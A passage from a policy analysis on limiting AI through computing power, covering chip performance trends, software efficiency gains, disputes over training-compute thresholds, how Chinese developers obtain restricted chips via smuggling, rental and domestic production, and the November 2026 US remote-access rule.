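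The trends are less certain than the decimals imply. The analysis uses peak speeds, which chips cannot sustain for long, and its price comparison excludes about a third of the chips because Nvidia rarely publishes prices. Some of the growth also came from a one-time change, the introduction in 2017 of "tensor cores", circuits built to multiply grids of numbers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, had earlier studied a wider range of chips and found annual growth of only 36 per cent in 16-bit speed. The two estimates of growth in speed per dollar are closer, at 41 and 30 per cent.

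Del Sozzo and colleagues also compared the fastest chip on sale in the United States with the fastest that Nvidia could export under the controls. The B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. Once the US government agreed in December 2025 to let approved customers buy the H200, the ratio fell to 3.54, the same as under the original 2022 rule.

Both ratios depend on the B300's unusual speed with 4-bit numbers. At 4 bits it performs about 14,000 trillion operations a second, a TPP of 56,000. At 8 bits it performs about 4,500 trillion, a TPP of 36,000, and the ratios shrink to about 15 and 2.3. Most training probably did not yet use 4-bit arithmetic in late 2025, so the 8-bit ratios are a better guide for that period.

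The gap narrows further when performance is measured per dollar. By the MIT team's figures, the B300 offered 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20 and 2.57 times as much as the H200. At 8 bits, its advantage per dollar over the H200 falls to about 1.7 times, close to the 1.4 times implied by a separate estimate from the Institute for Progress. So a headline gap of 23.6 times between two chips can mean a much smaller difference in what a given budget buys, provided the buyer can get enough chips.

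### How better software makes up for slower chips

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate this improvement from the falling price of chips. If a developer invests *i* dollars, the chips it can afford determine its total computing, *f_h*(*i*). Its algorithms then determine how good a model that computing produces:

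performance = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*))

A chip limit acts on *f_h* but doesn't stop *f_a* from improving. When both improve, the cost of training can fall sharply. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell in cost from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Better algorithms alone halved the computing needed for that task about every nine months between 2012 and 2022.

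For language models, a common estimate is that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use this figure in a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. At that rate, software progress makes up for a hardware handicap in

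years = ln(handicap) ÷ ln 3

| Handicap compared with the B300 | Size | Years of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| H20, by TPP | 23.6 times | 2.9 |
| H200, by TPP | 3.54 times | 1.2 |
| H20, by TPP per dollar | 5.16 times | 1.5 |
| H200, by TPP per dollar | 2.57 times | 0.9 |
| B30A cluster, by cost | 1.2 times | 0.2 |

The calculation assumes that the restricted developer gets every improvement. Pilz and colleagues suggest it may not, because leading companies have become steadily more secretive about their methods. OpenAI, for example, published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about how it built GPT-4 in 2023. But a shortage of chips also gives developers a reason to look for better methods. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reportedly trained with a few thousand H800 chips and reorganised the work among them to compensate for their slower links.

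Even with full access to new methods, the restricted developer doesn't catch up with its rivals. Suppose an unrestricted rival starts with 3.54 times as much computing power. After about 14 months, better methods let the restricted developer train the model its rival could train at the start, but the rival has used the same improvements and can now train something better. The rival's computing advantage stays at 3.54 times if neither side changes its hardware, and grows if the rival buys newer chips.

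Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of improving efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, and the performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model. In their example, a large company, a medium-sized company and an individual all start out unable to build a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large company becomes able to build one first, then the medium-sized company, then the individual. By the time the individual can do so, the large company has moved well beyond X.

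Sometimes a follower catches up because the leader has almost no room left to improve. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, for example. In other fields, such as financial trading, a leader may keep most of the rewards even with a slight advantage.

The performance effect makes export controls useful for holding back a rival, because the rival can keep improving and still stay a year behind. The access effect is a problem for limits meant to restrain everyone. If a capability is dangerous no matter who has it, a ceiling on chips only delays its arrival, and better software shortens the delay.

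By a rough calculation, a general freeze on chip improvement might delay a thousandfold increase in effective computing by five or six months. Effective computing combines the computing used in the largest training runs, which has grown about fourfold a year, with a threefold yearly gain from software, so it grows twelvefold a year. Chips' value for money improves by 41 per cent a year, which accounts for only a small part of this growth, and most of the rest comes from developers spending more. If chips stopped improving and everything else continued, effective computing would grow about 8.5-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take about 3.2 years instead of 2.8.

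The delay would be longer if developers could not keep increasing their spending. With flat spending, the same thousandfold increase would take 6.3 years without better chips and 4.8 years with them. A limit on speed per chip would probably cause a shorter delay than this, since manufacturers could still make each permitted chip cheaper. But these figures also rest on the assumption that software progress is independent of hardware. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a limit that made experiments scarce would also slow the threefold gain from software.

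### Has progress sped up?

The threefold estimate dates from 2024, and the pace of AI development has changed since then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

More recent evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, which investigated the AI company Anthropic in autumn 2026 with access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's main finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) METR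 thought AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration.

Capability also depends on how many chips a company has, so this doesn't mean that software efficiency is improving twice as fast as before. If it were, the computing needed for a given capability would now fall by a factor of nine each year, and better software would make up for a 3.54-fold handicap in about seven months and a 23.6-fold one in about 17 months.

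The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for how well the company's models predict unseen text after pretraining, their initial training. He reports the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of prediction error, so lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. The fall became much steeper in 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI credits this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation.

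A METR employee, speaking personally, put more weight on gains in computing efficiency, calling them a very large component of the acceleration in AI research (reproduced in thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The disagreement matters for policy because a limit on chips would slow developers if they are mostly adding chips, but its effect would wear off sooner than the threefold estimate suggests if they are mostly getting more from the chips they have.

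In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running a finished model, and it falls because of both better algorithms and cheaper hardware. If a law froze hardware, part of that decline would stop. Using 13 instead of 3 in the formula above would therefore exaggerate how quickly software makes up for a ban on better chips.

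### The dispute over training thresholds

The same progress weakens laws based on the FLOP used to train a model. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that fixed training thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main evidence is that small models increasingly outperform large ones. For example, Meta's Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over 20 times as many. She also objects that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and that the laws are vague enough about which operations to count that developers could exploit them.

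The comparison of Llama and Falcon is weaker than it looks because the thresholds count operations, not parameters. Meta trained its small Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives about 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. Llama, the better model, still took about a fifth as much computing, which supports Hooker's point, but this gap is much smaller than the roughly twentyfold difference in parameters.

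Hooker led the research laboratory of Cohere, an AI company that developed two of the efficient models she cites, Command R and Aya 23. Cohere made a shorter version of her case to policymakers in 2024. Its paper *The Limits of Thresholds* lists several ways to improve a model without a matching increase in the computing power used for training, including cleaner data, better model designs and distillation.

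In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gains much of the larger one's ability for a fraction of the FLOP, and may stay below the threshold that the larger model crossed. Distillation weakens a policy of denying chips to particular countries more than a policy of limiting everyone. A Chinese company short of chips can train its model on the outputs of an American model that was trained on better chips. If every country obeyed the same ceiling, no one would have a more capable model to learn from, although developers could still compress the best existing models into smaller ones.

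Developers can also use more computing when a model answers, by letting it reason at length or by having it write many answers and selecting the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of ways to regulate AI through its hardware, notes that such methods can greatly change the risk a model poses without changing its training FLOP. A chip limit also applies to this computing, but a limit on arithmetic speed alone restricts it only weakly. The H20, for example, ran language models for single users faster than the H100 despite its slower arithmetic.

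Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, reply that Hooker misjudged what thresholds are for. They agree that training FLOP is a crude proxy for risk, since it predicts a model's error, which predicts its abilities, which predict the harm it might do, and each prediction is imprecise. They defend it as a first filter because regulators can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can verify it without seeing trade secrets, and only well-funded developers reach the threshold. Closer tests of the models above the threshold should then determine what precautions a developer must take.

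They also deny that using better algorithms counts as evasion. A developer already using the best methods it knows can't cut its training computing without getting a worse model. By contrast, a company could often raise its model's score on a test, or lower it to avoid regulation, without changing much else.

This is a good defence of the European threshold, which triggers tests and reports and lets a developer argue that its model is harmless, but it doesn't support a ceiling on training compute. Heim and Koessler say that training FLOP alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must finally adopt. A ban above a fixed number of FLOP would let it do so, with no later stage for correcting mistakes. Justifying a ceiling also requires arguing, as MIRI does, that waiting for better evidence is too dangerous.

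Events have favoured Hooker on the importance of improvements made after pretraining. Heim and Koessler expected that such improvements would not let a model skip several generations of growth in computing, and they advised regulators to count pretraining alone. But thezvi points out that, in OpenAI's data, GPT-5.2 predicted text hardly better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from reasoning. The comparison may be off, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into fragments between the two models and the test set was small. But a regulator who had watched only pretraining would have missed most of this progress.

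### Lowering the line

Regulators could offset software improvements by lowering a threshold at the same rate. If software efficiency triples every year, a training threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP after five years to mark the same level of capability.

The law would then cover more and more developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 would exceed 10^26, even if governments left both thresholds unchanged. Lowering the thresholds would add many more, built by ever smaller companies and eventually by universities. Heim and Koessler see better algorithms as a reason to lower a threshold, but they see the growing burden on small developers, and experience showing that some models are safe, as reasons to raise it. They treat the pace of software progress as an upper limit on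 how fast a regulator might need to lower the threshold, since society may also get better at coping with a given capability.

The problem arises sooner for hardware. MIRI's proposal would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. If governments cut that limit threefold each year, it would reach one H100 in about two and a half years. A limit of 4,800 TPP per chip, lowered at the same pace, would fall to 1,600 after a year, well below the speed of Nvidia's RTX 4080 gaming card. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They doubt that governments could monitor all of these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

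Pachocki instead proposes that developers agree not to build models whose prediction error falls below a set level until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. This limit would not need adjusting as training becomes more efficient, because it measures the result of training. But no one can know that result for certain until training is well under way, and scores are hard to compare between companies that use different test data or divide text differently. The limit would also miss gains made after pretraining. A count of pretraining FLOP has the same weakness, as OpenAI's own figures show.

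### Governing only the frontier

A government could instead let the threshold rise with the industry and supervise only the most advanced models. Hooker recommends a similar threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a fixed share of each year's models, judged on several measures and not on FLOP alone. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold set at a tenth of the computing used for the largest model to date.

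Pilz and colleagues argue that dangerous abilities usually appear first in the models of the biggest spenders, so a regulator who watches a handful of companies will generally see them early. Regulators and developers then have time to prepare before others can reproduce those abilities, for instance by using the leading model to find and fix software flaws that weaker models will later be able to exploit.

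A threshold may cover a given level of capability for only a short time. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year and software keeps improving threefold, then in about 11 months a developer could match today's most capable model while staying under a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run at the time. The regulator would no longer be monitoring that level of capability, although it would be just as dangerous.

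Whether this matters depends on whether defence can keep up. Pilz and colleagues are fairly hopeful about computer security but much less so about biology, where even an excellent model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker model helped design. Some biological models also take little compute to train. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP, far less than any frontier model. And a threshold that rises with the largest model can't slow that model's development, though it can provide useful information and allow some preparation.

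### Restricting research

MIRI's proposed international agreement would restrict research that makes training more efficient. It would also ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on computing can't last without it. The arithmetic supports this. If training efficiency tripled every year, 10^24 FLOP would produce after about four years what takes 10^26 today, and after ten years what would now take about 6 × 10^28.

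Sudden advances could also weaken a chip limit. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Governments could see steady progress weakening their limit, but they might get little notice of another advance that large. An approach to AI unlike today's might need so little computing that no chip limit would affect it.

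The restrictions would cover research that makes general AI models more capable or that would undermine verification, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce them because relatively few people, probably thousands or tens of thousands, have the skills to contribute. Officials would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar technique would be a sign of forbidden research.

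The proposal gives up much of what made chips attractive to regulators. The 2023 LessWrong post proposed controlling chips because researchers are so hard to restrain. Tens of thousands of researchers are few compared with the chip industry's workforce, but they far outnumber the factories that make advanced chips, and they can take their knowledge across a border. Scher and colleagues also accept that powers to track researchers and inspect their work could serve an authoritarian government, though they think there is a greater danger in power being concentrated in whoever first builds a superintelligent system.

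The blogger felipecalerof proposes a milder version, a cap on each company's research computing, which would limit experiments but leave researchers free to think and publish. It would slow methods that need large-scale testing but not an insight that could be proved on a few chips, and no one knows how much of the threefold gain depends on each.

Either version becomes harder to enforce as AI systems take over more of the research. A government learns little from counting the people with the right skills if a company can run thousands of copies of a model that has them too. Scher and colleagues foresaw this in 2025 and wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate much of its own development. METR found that AI probably accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that this automation is already under way.

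## How restricted computing power is still obtained

A chip limit slows developers only if they go without the faster chips. The main test so far is China, where US export controls have restricted access to the most capable AI chips since October 2022. Besides buying the weakened chips that Nvidia designed for them, Chinese companies have kept obtaining computing power by buying smuggled chips, renting chips remotely from data centres abroad, and using chips made by Huawei and other Chinese firms.

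### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the amount of 8-bit arithmetic that one H100 can do, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The central estimate is about a third of China's computing power at the time, excluding chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

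Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted these for false or overstated allegations, then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling. The scaling, which affects the estimate most, relies on a guess that about a quarter of the trade is detected, so each chip in a known case counts as four. Epoch AI based that guess on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considered values as low as 10 per cent, at which each known chip would count as ten.

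At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, compared with 530,000 from the export end. Epoch AI then blended the two results, which narrowed the range. Some of that extra precision is doubtful, because both methods rely on press investigations and probably count some of the same chips.

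The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington research institute, had earlier estimated the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. It based this partly on 132 listings for controlled chips on Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who mentioned their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 processors per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied around 100,000 H100s in all. CNAS warned that these data were probably unreliable. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025.

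| Smuggled into China | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (Zakaria) | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 (Zakaria) | 466,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (Zakaria) | 663,000 |

The estimates differ more on computing power than on the number of chips, mainly because Epoch AI assumes that smugglers carried more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in 2025. The estimates roughly agree, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method to count sellers.

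Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the largest American prosecution, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, over a quarter of the central estimate. Customs figures can disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large.

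Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. In the first, prosecutors charged several employees of the American server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent servers on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth arrived there, all of it in April and May 2025. In the second, Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly smuggled. American officials have confirmed a criminal investigation. By April 2026, however, courts had tested few of the allegations on the list.

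Tighter rules can also make smuggling more profitable. After the United States began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025, smugglers moved over $1 billion of AI chips into China in about three months, according to *Financial Times* reporting that Epoch AI cites. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so American officials have to stop them before they arrive. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring exporters to equip controlled chips with location verification. A working system might have shown where Megaspeed's missing processors were.

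### Rented chips

Until recently, a Chinese company could legally use restricted chips by renting them. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) banned unlicensed shipments of advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. But BIS had also advised that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the operator ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Demand moved to China's neighbours, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

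Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asia by November 2025, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). Chinese companies typically leased data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran. Chinese law bars companies from taking private data out of the country, so they had to train in China when customising a model with a Chinese client's data. DeepSeek trained in China on Nvidia chips it had bought before the bans.

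Rented chips supplied about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. They supplied about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or a third, of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative, and in April it put the overall share at more than a third. The Institute for Progress estimates that the share could be a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, which cites Nikkei Asia.

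These figures depend on guesses about who uses each data centre. ChinaTalk selected the sites whose tenants are probably Chinese from Epoch AI's data on large data centres. About 94 per cent of the overseas capacity it found was at three sites in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. This concentration should make renting much easier to police than smuggling, because officials know where the buildings are and who owns them.

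ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled the pool of rented computing power. BIS returned the applications without approving or denying them.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to computing power rented remotely. Its threshold for Chinese customers is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), equal to about 750 H100s but only about 214 of Nvidia's newer B300s. ChinaTalk's estimate of the total computing power rented is nearly 1,600 times that threshold.

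Operators can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among connected sites. Data centres count as one if a network lets them share resources and balance work as a single whole, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Unconnected sites count separately, but they are of little use for training one large model.

A chip seller must find out who will use the chips by obtaining evidence of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this evidence, the law presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The restrictions also apply to a customer from elsewhere if it is training models for a Chinese company.

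Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold need a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Officials will decide case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that the rule lists no factors for them to consider. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences because of the risk of diversion. For these shipments, the rule does list factors, which according to The National Law Review (2026) are American security, the quality of the country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. Holland & Knight adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need licences, except in transactions involving only preapproved companies.

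The largest gap may be the exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. DayOne, which runs two of the three Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The same chips can rank videos or train a language model, so the size of the gap depends largely on how strictly BIS checks how they are used. McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, told ChinaTalk that a broad reading could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, although ChinaTalk expects officials to address this.

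The rule's legal basis is open to dispute. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule already covered chips bought for a data centre where a Chinese remote user had more than half of the computing power. It has invited companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Nvidia had reportedly told data-centre clients to keep Chinese customers to 49 per cent of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. That share would satisfy the older test, but in a centre with 2,000 H100s it exceeds the new threshold.

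Morrison Foerster calls the claim about past conduct contestable. WilmerHale points out that BIS had lobbied for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed one. The House of Representatives had passed the bill, but the Senate had not. A company challenging the rule in court could cite this history.

### What Chinese developers expect to lose

Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents the chips it trains on and prefers suppliers abroad. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). The person said capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026,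 and the person thought K4 might slip to about mid-2027.

Moonshot has abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to reporting cited by The Business Times. It has looked to Europe instead and discussed leasing clusters of 8,000 or more processors, at first mainly to run models. But the November rule applies worldwide, and even 8,000 H100s would be more than ten times its threshold.

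Z.AI, another Beijing developer, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. One source told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at stopping distillation of their models, so the restrictions can't be the only cause. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026; "SI", for "super intelligence", is the US government's current term for AI), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the measures against distillation to slow updates to existing models first, and the loss of rented chips to slow the large training runs behind new ones.

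Shortages of computing power began before the rule. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions soon after releasing K3. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked computing power, according to *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted in the *Hindustan Times*.

ChinaTalk modelled how much the rule would delay China in reaching a given amount of computing power, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Each 10 per cent of rented computing that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay, the figure in the article's title, would require the rule to stop roughly half. Uncertainty about how much it will stop explains about half the spread in the model's results. The delay in AI capability would probably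 be shorter, since Chinese developers can still learn from, distil or steal American models.

Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete cut-off, while ChinaTalk's depends on how many licences officials approve and how much computing power still gets through via middlemen. Both are forecasts made within weeks of the rule, before the deadline for existing data centres.

### Huawei and domestic production

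Some of Huawei's supposedly domestic chips came from Taiwan. Allen reported in a March 2025 analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies that TSMC had made more than two million dies for Huawei's Ascend 910B, ordered through intermediaries. Huawei was already on an American blacklist and could not lawfully have ordered them itself. Each Ascend 910C combines two of these dies, so the purchase could supply about a million 910Cs. By comparison, the *Wall Street Journal* reports that Huawei planned to make around 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026.

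The United States responded by making chip factories check their customers more carefully. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule leaves Chinese designers fewer ways to overcome this presumption. TSMC and Samsung have since begun pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and the phone maker Xiaomi, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited by ChinaTalk.

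Chinese production of AI chips falls well short of domestic demand. Controls on chipmaking machines make it hard for Chinese factories to produce good chips in quantity, and memory is probably an even tighter constraint than processor dies. China can make many more dies than it can equip with high-bandwidth memory, which is also under American export controls. The Chinese memory maker CXMT may ease the shortage as it expands production in 2027 and 2028.

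Huawei has installed many of its chips at one of China's largest data centres, in Inner Mongolia, but the site has only about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the United States. Software is also a handicap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that for at least a few years developers will prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them.

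DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend processors, according to people familiar with the work. If it succeeds, this would be the best demonstration yet of Huawei's chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 is a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

### Do the controls make China self-reliant?

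Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that America is better off if China depends on American technology than if it builds an industry outside American control. Some evidence supports him. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that executives at Tencent and Alibaba expect Chinese developers to rely increasingly on domestic chips, and that Zhang Yi, who runs a Chinese technology research firm, thinks the restrictions could speed up this shift. Each developer that rewrites its software for Huawei also becomes a customer who can help the company find faults.

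In a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argued that Huawei was nonetheless falling further behind. Using the company's published plans, he projected that the total computing power it produced would fall from about 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to about 2 per cent in 2027, even with a large increase in chip production. Huawei has since announced more chips for 2027 to 2029, and the *Wall Street Journal* reports that those due in 2027 will still trail Nvidia's best.

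Both positions can be true, because Huawei can improve faster as a result of the controls and still fall further behind Nvidia, which is improving too. Chan expects something like this. He predicts that the gap between Chinese and leading American models will widen in the near term, while Chinese developers become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. That would suit a government trying to keep its lead, but China's independence would be a loss for a government that wanted to restrain everyone, because other governments could no longer use a shared supply chain as leverage.

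It is also unclear how much the controls contributed to China's drive for self-reliance. The January 2026 rule could have allowed large exports of the H200, but Beijing blocked imports of the chip to protect its own industry, according to Tom's Hardware. By then, looser American rules would probably not have kept China dependent on American chips. It is much harder to know whether they would have done so before 2022, when Beijing had less reason to fear being cut off.

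### From a rival to everyone

China's experience suggests that limits on chips can still constrain a country even when some chips are smuggled in. By Epoch AI's central estimate, smuggled chips supplied a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025 but only about 3 per cent of the world's. This implies that China had roughly 9 per cent of the world's computing power within its borders, including the smuggled chips.

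A limit that applied to everyone would leave fewer advanced chips to smuggle or rent. Blackwell chips are in Johor and on the Chinese black market because TSMC is allowed to make them and Nvidia is allowed to sell them to customers outside China. If factories stopped making such chips for anybody, smugglers and data centres would have only the existing stock. A country outside the agreement could still make its own chips, but Huawei's difficulties suggest this would be slow, at least while that country had trouble buying chipmaking machines.

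A general limit could be harder to enforce than export controls. American officials had strong reasons to keep chips from a rival, but hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents probably still reached it. Under a general limit, they would have to police the largest American companies, which would have the most money to spend on evading it and considerable influence over the officials.

The rules also changed too often for anyone to measure the effect of a fixed limit. The United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, abandoned a worldwide licensing plan in May, and relented on the H20 in July. It opened the way for the H200 the following January and restricted rentals in November. Companies acted ahead of the rules too, as when DeepSeek stocked up on Nvidia chips.

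No one has seen how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. ChinaTalk's estimate of a months-long delay comes from comparing two versions of a model, and the setbacks that developers report have several causes. If Kimi K4 does arrive a year after K3, Moonshot will have lost time to both the rental rule and the American safeguards against distillation, and it won't be possible to tell from the release date how much of the delay each caused.

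## Whether one country's limit shifts development abroad

US export controls hold back a country that was already behind. If the United States limited its own developers instead, it could cause two problems. Some of the forbidden work might move abroad, so that AI development worldwide slowed by less than intended. Economists who study climate policy call this leakage. Even if no work moved, the United States might suffer a competitive disadvantage, because its developers would stop the forbidden work while foreign developers carried on as before and caught up.

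The leakage rate puts a number on the movement:

leakage rate = increase abroad caused by the rule ÷ reduction at home caused by the rule

Suppose developers in one country use 80 units of computing power a year to build advanced AI, and developers everywhere else use 20. The country limits its developers to 30 units, and 15 of the 50 lost units move abroad. The leakage rate is 15 ÷ 50, or 30 per cent. World use falls from 100 units to 65, so the rule slows AI development overall. But the country's developers used to use four times as much computing power as all their foreign rivals, and now they use 30 units to their rivals' 35.

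With no leakage, the country that set the limit would still be ahead by 30 units to 20, but a stricter limit of 15 units would put it behind. World use would rise only if the leakage rate exceeded 100 per cent.

If the rivals were going to double their computing power anyway, from 20 units to 40, the extra 20 would erode the country's lead but would not count as leakage, because the rule didn't cause them. Measuring leakage therefore requires an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. No government has yet put such a limit on its own AI industry, so there has been no leakage rate to measure.

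### What carbon rules suggest

The best-studied parallel is climate policy, where some countries have capped or taxed carbon emissions and others have not. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) pooled 310 estimates from 25 economic modelling studies of carbon leakage, the share of emissions cuts in countries with carbon limits or taxes that is offset by increases elsewhere. Without border measures, the estimates mostly ran from 5 to 25 per cent, with a mean of 14 per cent. When the modelled countries also charged for the carbon in their imports, the mean fell to 6 per cent.

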